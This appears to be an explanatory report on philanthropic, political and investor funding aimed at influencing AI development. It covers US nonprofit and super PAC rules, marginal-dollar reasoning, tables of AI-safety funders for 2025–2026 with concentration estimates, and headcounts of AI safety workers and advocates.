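# Who pays to influence AI development, and where additional money counts

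## What are the ways to influence AI development, and what is a marginal dollar?

Foundations, individual donors, companies, investors and political committees spend money to influence artificial intelligence (AI). Some pay for research into making AI systems safe, some lobby for or against new laws, and some buy shares in the companies that build them. Most of this spending concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

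The people who pay to influence AI development want different things. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish donors who worry mainly about extreme risks, up to human extinction, from an AI ethics movement that focuses on bias, transparency and power. Many investors and technology companies want faster development and lighter regulation. For all of them, whether more money would change anything depends partly on which method of influence they fund.

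### Routes to influence

There are eight main routes, and they differ in whose behaviour the payer hopes to change.

- Research grants pay people to find or test something, in the hope that developers will adopt the result or legislators will act on it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory with an annual budget under $3 million, studies how AI systems make decisions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).
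- Training programmes change whom developers, research groups and governments can hire. One of them, SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers.
- Advocacy starts with the public and works through public opinion on legislators and on company staff. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed.
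- Lobbying has a narrower target. Lobbyists ask legislators to support or oppose legislation, or urge voters to ask them.
- Election spending tries to move voters. The payer wants a different set of legislators, or sitting legislators who expect money for or against them at the next election.
- Investment gives the buyer a stake in a developer, and sometimes votes or a board seat, with which to press its managers. Buying new shares from the company (a primary investment) also gives it cash to build with. Buying existing shares from another holder (a secondary investment) does not.
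- Founders of a company can set its rules from the start and hope that competitors copy them. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic.
- Employees of a developer can try to move their colleagues and managers. They contribute working time rather than money. Amodei and another researcher, Paul Christiano, each led OpenAI's safety team at different times.

A single funder may use several routes at once. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has given grants to EleutherAI and bought a stake in Anthropic, saying it wanted to maintain ethical commitments there. It has also supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Funders therefore also work through courts and regulators, although much less of the money discussed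 here goes to those routes.

### Legal vehicles in the United States

The legal vehicle a donor chooses determines how the money may be used and who finds out about it. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a guide from the US Congressional Research Service, sets out the rules for nonprofits. Nonprofits known as 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s are named after the paragraphs of the tax code that define them.

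| Vehicle | Are gifts tax-deductible? | Lobbying | Elections | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | Limited | None | No, but the tax authority receives the names of large donors |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Yes | A 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure | None | Yes, for large donors |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Generally no | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, if not the main activity | Generally no |
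| Super PAC | No | Not its function | Unlimited, without coordination with candidates | Yes, but the original source may stay hidden |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Under the rules of the 501(c)(3) that holds it | None | Generally no |

A public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of what it does. Because that phrase has no fixed meaning, Congress lets charities choose a numerical test instead. Under this test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

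For example, a charity that spends $1.5 million a year may put up to $225,000 of it into lobbying. The allowance reaches its $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million, and a larger budget doesn't increase it. Few charities use the test; Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of those eligible had chosen it.

Much policy work does not legally count as lobbying. A charity may publish nonpartisan analysis, testify when a legislature officially asks it to, and talk to government agencies about matters other than legislation. A research institute that studies AI regulation can therefore remain a 501(c)(3), while a group that wants a particular bill to pass may prefer to be a 501(c)(4).

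A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may have lobbying as its primary activity, but not campaign work. The IRS, the US tax authority, has no fixed percentage at which campaign work becomes primary; it looks at the money, staff time and other resources used for each activity. Trade associations, which fall under 501(c)(6), may lobby and campaign on much the same terms. Since 2020, both types have reported the size of large gifts to the IRS without the givers' names, though they must keep the names on file in case the IRS asks.

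A super PAC spends money on elections. It may take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, as the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains. It must report its donors, but the original source of the money does not always appear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing lists the 501(c)(4), but the people who funded that group can stay unnamed.

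A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in, cannot take the money back, and recommends grants later. Sponsors nearly always follow the recommendations (Gravelle 2022, *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)*). Private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum, so money can sit in them for years. Sponsors report their grants to the IRS as a total for all accounts, so anyone counting AI philanthropy from tax returns will miss some of the donors. They will also count the same money twice if they add gifts into the accounts to grants out of them.

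### What is a marginal dollar?

The marginal dollar is the next dollar added to what is already being spent. It can be worth much more or much less than the average dollar.

A hypothetical charity that studies AI safety spends its first $1 million on the best team it can find, which produces ten studies that developers use. With each of the next eight $1 million donations, it hires good but less exceptional people, who produce five such studies. After spending $9 million, the charity has produced 50 useful studies, an average of about 5.6 per $1 million. It spends the tenth million on a communications office, which leads developers to use one more study. A donor who judged the charity by its average would have expected five or six more from that million.

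If V(x) is the value a charity produces with a budget of x, its average value per dollar is V(x)/x, and the marginal value of the next million is V(x + 1 million) − V(x). Marginal value often falls as budgets grow, because sensible managers fund the best work first. There are exceptions. If developers never read the charity's studies, a communications office added later could be its most valuable purchase. A new organisation may also need a minimum sum for computing power and senior staff before it produces anything. These exceptions are one reason for caution about neglectedness, the idea that an extra unit of money or work achieves more where few resources have gone so far.

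GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, uses the term "room for more funding" for the question of what an additional donation would lead to. One of its examples is Smile Train, a surgery charity that GiveWell thought had enough money for its core programme but too few skilled surgeons. AI safety can also be limited by a shortage of skilled people. Campos and Schiff write that demand for the field's few experts surged after 2022, and a grant cannot quickly produce an experienced researcher.

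Restricting a gift to one programme may not make that programme any larger, because a charity with unrestricted money can move it out of the programme the donor has chosen. To address this, GiveWell asked charities what they would do at several levels of funding and later checked whether they had done it. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) calculates how much more a charity could use by taking the total the charity believes it can use effectively and subtracting the income GiveWell expects from its regular donors. The weakness of this figure is that it relies on the charity's own belief, and by GiveWell's account, charities almost never say that they have enough.

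Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the case of Alice, who wins a grant for a line of research that ten other teams are also pursuing. If one of them would have found her results anyway, the grant achieved much less than one would think from her publications. A gift's impact also depends on how other donors respond. Suppose a foundation gives a charity $1 million and a second foundation, seeing the gap filled, withdraws $1 million of its own. The charity's budget has not changed, so the gift's real effect is whatever the second foundation does with the money it kept.

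All of these estimates require a correct figure for how much money the recipient already has. A commitment is money promised or approved, while a disbursement is money already paid. Large commitments usually take years to pay out, and some are never paid in full.

### A short history to 2025

Before 2015, work on AI risk had little funding, and it came from few people. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which a handful of private donors supported. Yudkowsky introduced the largest donor, Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor.

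In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. In the announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished, OpenAI said that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. That account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives a similar total of about $137 million over the first four years. By either account, donations came to roughly a seventh of the announced sum. Campos and Schiff mistakenly describe the $1 billion pledge, which the press has often repeated, as a donation. The size of Musk's contribution was still in dispute years later. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment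 to OpenAI* reported that, in the suit he brought in 2024, a lawyer questioned him about how much he had actually given.

Other donors paid for AI research more generally. The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million in 2018 for a college of computing. By 2017 a joint initiative on the ethics and governance of AI had raised $26 million from Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman.

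Open Philanthropy, a foundation that got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the largest funder of work on extreme risks. It began making grants in the area in 2015 and had given $330 million by 2023. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The foundation's most disputed grant was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics argue that the money helped OpenAI succeed, and that this sped up AI progress and so raised the risks the foundation wanted to reduce. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the same sum anyway, so the grant at most brought the money a little sooner, barely changed the pace of AI, and may have bought the foundation some say over safety. But if the money was so easy to replace, it is not obvious why OpenAI would have given up any influence for it. The grant was also not small for its time, at more than a fifth of the $137 million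 in donations. Critics, for their part, need to show that no other funder would have stepped in, which cannot be tested directly.

Donors soon no longer had a role in building the largest models. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company under its nonprofit board to raise more capital. This later changed who could influence OpenAI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, funders such as Open Philanthropy moved quickly into policy and governance.

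That same month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had become a significant source of AI safety grants within a few months, and it immediately stopped paying. Some organisations lost money they had been promised, and some faced demands to return money they had already received.

Technology companies had lobbied on AI for years, but in 2025 they and their investors also started spending heavily on elections. In August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC network called Leading the Future, which opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation. Meta set up its own super PACs. In November two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, announced a rival effort to support candidates who favour AI safeguards.

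## How many philanthropic funders are there, and how much do they give?

Philanthropists were funding AI safety research long before technology investors began funding AI election campaigns, and philanthropic giving is rising quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund is one of the thirteen because it runs a website where donors pay for projects that people post.

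Manifund describes its numbers as "often best guesses", and the 2026 column combines grants with forecasts, fundraising goals and promises, so neither total is a sum of payments. The table gives the basis for each figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Basis | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | Grants in its public database | $1B | Forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | No AI safety grants | $250M | Manifund's guess |
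| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Money directed, by a staff member's account | $200M | Target, from a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Estimate | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100M | Fundraising target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | Recommended grants | $64M | Recommended grants, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | Did not yet exist | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
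| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15M | Manifund's guess | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | Announced grants | $20M | Manifund's guess |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | Under $10,000 in small grants | $11M | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | – | About $10M | Guess from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
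| Manifund | $6M | Donations through its website | $8M | Donations to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | Grants in its predecessor's database | $4M | Estimate from its predecessor's remaining money |
| **Sum of unlike figures** | **$566M** | | **$1,852M** | |

In the 2026 column, only the figures for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund are based mainly on grants already made or recommended. Together they come to $83 million. The 2025 total is probably too low, because it includes no figure for Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Growth between the two years is therefore probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

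Some of the thirteen funders spend the fortune of one person or family. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, fund Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was SFF's only funder until 2026. The German technology investor Jan Beckers pays for the GTR fund.

Others direct or pass on other people's money. Longview advises wealthy donors. Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen such donors, and AISTOF pools donors' gifts for urgent projects. At Lightcone Commons, part-time evaluators advise several donors at once on which grants to make. BlueDot, a training organisation, gives small grants to people entering the field. The Transformative AI Fund, which also makes small grants, replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit,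 funds animal welfare as well as AI work.

Manifund's count of thirteen funders depends on which ones it includes. Its other database, Trace, holds more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion, with dated grants going back to 2007. The Bulletin's table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7.08 million in 2025, more than Manifund did. It also leaves out the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, which once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, though Manifund says that money seems never to have materialised. Most of the missing funders are small, so adding them would lengthen the list without changing the total much.

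### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient's own figures show how fast the largest funder has grown. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building, meaning the training and support of people and organisations:

| Year | Amount | Status |
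|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M | Committed |
| 2025 | $351M | Committed |
| 2026 | Over $1B | Forecast in September |

The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026, more than the $330 million it had given to reduce extreme risks from AI in all the years up to 2023. These figures exclude biosecurity, where the foundation's grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

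Six months earlier, in March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations and enlarging old ones both take up scarce staff time. The forecast for the year then rose to almost three times the 2025 total. The March forecast was too low, which shows that funders' forecasts can be badly wrong within a single year.

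Manifund counts $409 million in Coefficient grants for 2025, while Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. Manifund added the published grants of Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund, $324.3 million, to $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of that $85 million may have nothing to do with AI. Coefficient's series covers a set of activities rather than a fund. Its label doesn't mention AI policy, so it may omit some grants that Manifund includes.

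The public database is also incomplete. It lists 189 grants from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025, but according to the chief executive's letter, there were more than 200 grants for technical safety research alone. That research received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

The gap is much wider for 2026. The two funds' published grants for the year come to about $287 million, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. Three large grants are missing from the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

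Coefficient also changes its database entries for past years. It adds grants late and sometimes seems to redate or reclassify them. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million. People who download the database at different times can therefore get different totals for the same past year.

Coefficient's series also differs from yearly payments because it counts commitments, and many of its large grants run for several years. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three, or about $23 million a year if Coefficient pays it evenly. If $1 billion in commitments includes many such grants, well under $1 billion will reach grantees in 2026, and some will arrive in 2027 and 2028 even if Coefficient makes no new commitments.

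Outside trackers add their own errors. Trace estimates that AISTOF will give $25 million in 2026, while the Bulletin puts the figure at $40 million, based on private communication. Most of Trace's figure is a lump estimate, because its database itemises only 9% of AISTOF's giving. Even a small fund's public database can be incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's omits about 123 of its grants, worth $4.9 million. Trackers that use only itemised grants will generally undercount, while those that use announcements risk counting money that is never paid out.

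### The OpenAI Foundation and the other large rows

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, has the second-largest figure for 2026, which is also the least certain of the large ones. Its first tax filing since the company's restructuring listed holdings of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes it the largest US charity by assets, though it began 2025 with only about $14 million.

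The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). These grants were meant to strengthen local communities and widen access to AI's benefits, so Manifund's figure of zero for the foundation's AI safety funding that year is reasonable.

Its safety money comes from a programme called AI resilience, run by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme has four areas:

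- protection against engineered pandemics;
- cybersecurity for important institutions that cannot afford enough of it;
- the safety of AI models themselves, including independent testing;
- the effects of AI on young people.

Only one of the four is about the behaviour of AI models, and the announcement does not divide the $130 million among them. Manifund's estimate of $250 million assumes that the foundation will nearly double the announced sum and counts the whole programme as AI safety. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

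Press coverage has focused on larger numbers. Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". Much of the first billion is for other purposes. The foundation announced $100 million in grants for disease research in April. In September it added more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). In October it awarded another $50 million to 163 community nonprofits, listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

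The $1 billion also counts signed agreements rather than cash paid out. By late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to reporting by the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by December approvals had reached $1 billion over eight months and payments had reached hundreds of millions. The full $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

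The figures in the next three rows also need discounting. Longview once said in its hiring material that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but it has taken that page down and now says only that the year will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Astralis said in an August job advertisement that it had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Those amounts seem to be money raised rather than granted, because the same advertisement sets a goal of making $100 million in grants in 2027.

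SFF's figure is firmer, though it has also changed. SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, about double the top of its estimated range. It had first announced a slightly larger sum. In October it withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Three smaller rounds were still pending in November, two of them for climate change and animal welfare.

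### How concentrated is the money?

Thirteen names suggest more variety than the field has. A better measure asks how many funders of equal size would be as concentrated as the actual group. To find it, take each funder's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₃²)

If four funders each gave a quarter of the money, the square of each share would be 1/16. The squares would add up to 1/4, and N, which is 1 divided by that sum, would be 4. If one funder gave 97% and the other three gave 1% each, N would be about 1.1. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

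Applied to Manifund's figures, the calculation runs as follows.

| Funder | Share in 2025 | Share squared | Share in 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 0.003 | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 5.4% | 0.003 |
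| SFF | 6.2% | 0.004 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| The other seven together | 5.7% | 0.001 | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| **Sum of squares** | | **0.541** | | **0.330** |
| **Effective number of funders (N)** | | **1.8** | | **3.0** |

(For the other seven, the table adds up the squares of their separate shares.)

Coefficient's giving more than doubles, but its share falls from 72% to 54% because giving by the rest of the group grows faster, from $157 million to $852 million. That growth raises the effective number of funders from 1.8 to 3.0.

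Much of the $852 million is the uncertain money described above. If the OpenAI Foundation gives the $130 million it has described, Longview and Macroscopic repeat their 2025 giving, and Astralis stops at the $60 million it had mobilised by August, the 2026 total drops to $1.48 billion. Coefficient's share then rises to 67%, and the effective number of funders is 2.1. The field would have grown a great deal but would depend on one funder almost as much as before. Dependence on Coefficient could fall instead if it gives less than it forecast.

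The disagreement over Coefficient's 2025 total matters much less here. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's $409 million raises the effective number of funders for 2025 from 1.8 to 2.0.

Some grantees have fewer funders to approach because they refuse money connected to AI developers. Astralis, for example, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. If an organisation also refused money from the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets are mostly a stake in OpenAI, its effective number of funders in 2026 would be 2.4, even by Manifund's generous figures.

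### Double counting and shared donors

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row. The clear cases are small:

- Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. BlueDot has other donors, so Coefficient's money may cover only part of the $11 million in its row.
- AISTOF made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's website, where they count again.
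- The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first Lightcone Commons round.

Removing all of this, including the whole of BlueDot's row, lowers the 2026 total by about $16 million, or less than 1%. Other overlaps are harder to estimate. Astralis and Macroscopic are running a joint call for proposals on the role of middle powers in AI, with a budget of around $10 million according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026). If both funders include that sum in their plans, the table counts it twice.

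Shared donors affect the count more than repeated grants do. Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient's money, and in 2026 he also joined SFF as its second funder. He is contributing $29.03 million to its main round, and Tallinn is contributing $34.10 million. When Lightcone Commons launched, its organisers expected about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn for the first round, though Tallinn's money was conditional on others giving as much. So three rows of the table that look independent depend partly on the same two people.

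If we count donors instead of funds, Moskovitz and Tuna account for 56% of the 2026 money, and the effective number falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Counting this way means moving Moskovitz's $34 million from SFF and Lightcone Commons to Coefficient's row, combining Tallinn's two contributions, and removing the double counting.

This assumes that everything Coefficient gives is the couple's money, which overstates their share. Coefficient Giving reported that more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. If other donors also supplied a fifth of its AI money in 2026, the couple's share would be about 45% and the effective number of donors would be close to 4. Longview's and Astralis's rows also combine several donors, so the effective number would be higher still.

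The number of donors matters most for the risk that grantees lose funding because one fortune shrinks or one donor loses interest, as happened when FTX collapsed. For applicants, the number of decision-makers matters more. Coefficient's staff choose its grants regardless of who supplies the money, so an applicant they reject loses access to roughly half to two-thirds of the philanthropic funding in the table. This concentration also makes it more likely that a smaller donor's gift only replaces money Coefficient would have given.

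### Foundations concerned with rights, labour and democracy

Manifund's list covers funders who describe their work as AI safety, and most of them worry about catastrophe. A separate group of foundations worries about AI's effects on jobs, schools and democratic institutions, and about the power of technology companies. Its largest joint effort is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that launched in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. The members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and Kapor foundations and Omidyar Network, according to The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity*.

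Humanity AI also wants to influence developers. Its founders aim to reduce wealthy companies' control over the direction of AI, according to AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence*. They are trying to do this mainly through workers, teachers, artists and civic groups, and through the rules these people can get adopted.

The pledge averages $100 million a year. Members make some grants together and others on their own with advice from the group, as Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reported. The pooled grants have been slow to go out. In May 2026 the coalition announced "more than $18 million" in pooled grants, but Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that only $8 million of this went to named recipients, twelve organisations in all. The other $10 million was for a later open competition.

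Humanity AI (2026) opened that competition on 10 September, inviting US nonprofits to propose community-led projects in education, work and the arts. Almost a year after launch, the coalition had set aside about $18 million, of which it had awarded $8 million, which is 1.6% of its five-year pledge. Adding the May and September announcements together gives $28 million because it counts the competition money twice.

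The members' separate grants would raise the figure. For instance, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announces $10 million in what the foundation calls aligned grantmaking. Such grants make the pledge difficult to judge from outside, because a foundation that already funds journalism or labour rights could label part of its usual work as aligned. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* promises "new investments", but checking this would require data on each member's AI-related giving before and after October 2025.

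The two traditions also overlap. Packard, a Humanity AI member, gave the International Dialogues on AI Safety $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The Dialogues bring leading scientists together to work on reducing AI risks. The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people, which Manifund counts as AI safety, would fit in Humanity AI's programme.

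Adding Humanity AI to the 2026 table leaves the money nearly as concentrated as before. At the coalition's average of $100 million a year, the total rises to about $1.95 billion and Coefficient's share falls from 54% to 51%. The effective number of funders rises from 3.0 to 3.3 if the coalition counts as one funder. If its ten members count separately at $10 million each, the list grows from 13 names to 23, but the effective number rises only to 3.4. If only the $8 million in pooled grants counts, the effective number is 3.1.

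A looser definition would change the total far more. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and small-scale farming, according to AP's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. That sum is as large as Coefficient's forecast for the year, but it is a commitment rather than a year's giving, and most of it is for using AI. But the foundation has also brought Anthropic, Google and about 60 other partners into an effort to make AI tools work in more languages, which could affect how companies train their models. A count of money for shaping AI that includes the whole billion should also include the OpenAI Foundation's community and health grants, since they have much the same purpose.

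## How many researchers, advocates and lobbyists are at work?

Much of the money that philanthropists give to AI safety pays salaries, so another way to measure the field is to count the people working in it. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one full-time person. Some counts use other units, so the rows below can't be directly added or compared.

| Group | Number | Unit | Date |
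|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety workers | About 600 | FTEs worldwide | September 2025 |
| Non-technical AI safety workers | About 500 | FTEs worldwide | September 2025 |
| Lobbyists on AI in Washington | 3,570 | People who reported AI work at least once | 2025 |
| Technology lobbyists in Brussels | 890 | Full-time lobbyists on all digital policy | 2025 |
| Staff of four AI developers | Over 11,000 | Employees in all roles | March 2026 |
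| Staff of AI safety funders | 140 | FTEs | November 2026 |
| New research fellows | 2,000 to 2,500 | People finishing a training programme | 2026, forecast |

### McAleese's headcount

The first two rows come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Technical workers test AI models, study their inner workings or look for ways to make them behave as intended. Non-technical workers work on policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

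He listed organisations he found with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He called the result an "intuitive guess". Where an organisation also did other work, he guessed what share of its staff worked on safety. At large companies he counted only teams that work on safety full-time. His estimates total 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations, and his table of non-technical organisations adds up to 489.

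McAleese's growth curves suggest that technical FTEs grow by 21% a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30%. These rates are less reliable than the totals, because his model counts each organisation's current staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the model's 2010 figures. This overstates early staffing and understates growth. The same method gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022, compared with the 300 he estimated at the time. Depending on the 2022 figure, technical FTEs grew by 56% to 100% in three years, or 16% to 26% a year.

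The fivefold rise in non-technical work is harder to believe. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs, and they may well have had more than 100 between them at the time, so some of the rise probably comes from a longer list of organisations. But the number of researchers who give AI governance as their field on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period, so there was real growth too.

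No one seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, and the list is out of date. Timaeus, listed with 8 FTEs, has since merged into Resolution, the new alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. BlueDot, which isn't on the list, grew from 6 people to 20 in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within another year, Manifund reports.

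### Is 1,100 too low?

A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who do AI safety work, and McAleese agreed. His list leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a group that calls itself an AI safety group, and it misses many Chinese research groups. In a 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese had already suspected that safety research was growing faster in universities than in new nonprofits.

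The same researcher put CHAI at 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10. University groups make up about 130 of the 604 technical FTEs. If McAleese had undercounted all of them by the same proportion, correcting the error would add only about 100 FTEs, but adding the groups he never listed could change the total much more.

Other errors inflated the count. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He also listed Apart Research twice, and correcting this lowered the technical total from 620 to 604.

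Another commenter noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, his current count is probably also too low, by 50% to 100%. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that his assumption of constant staffing also raised the figures for past years. This weakens the commenter's argument, because the part of the increase that came from that assumption is not evidence of missing people.

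The largest known gap in these counts concerns the AI companies themselves. McAleese's tables give OpenAI 25 FTEs, Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 40 and Meta 5, a total of 110. According to a summary on the website Mentat, Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives her own rough estimate of about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at Elon Musk's xAI.

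McAleese and Olson probably defined safety work differently, because six months of hiring can't explain an eightfold difference at OpenAI. A company's safety staff can include people who stop users from misusing its products. Replacing McAleese's 110 with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's overall total from about 1,100 to about 1,350.

The highest estimate, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, is that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the leading companies and in academia, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. This is compatible with McAleese's number because it covers more kinds of people. Together, the estimates suggest that at least 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in late 2025, that 1,400 to 1,700 is plausible, and that the total reaches several thousand only under a broad definition.

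### Advocates

Few of these people campaign. McAleese labels nine organisations as advocacy groups, with 79 FTEs in total. The largest are Pause AI with 20, The Future Society with 18, and ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute with 10 each. Pause AI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (5) have all called for a pause or a ban on the most advanced systems. These four have 45 FTEs between them, about 4% of McAleese's count for the field.

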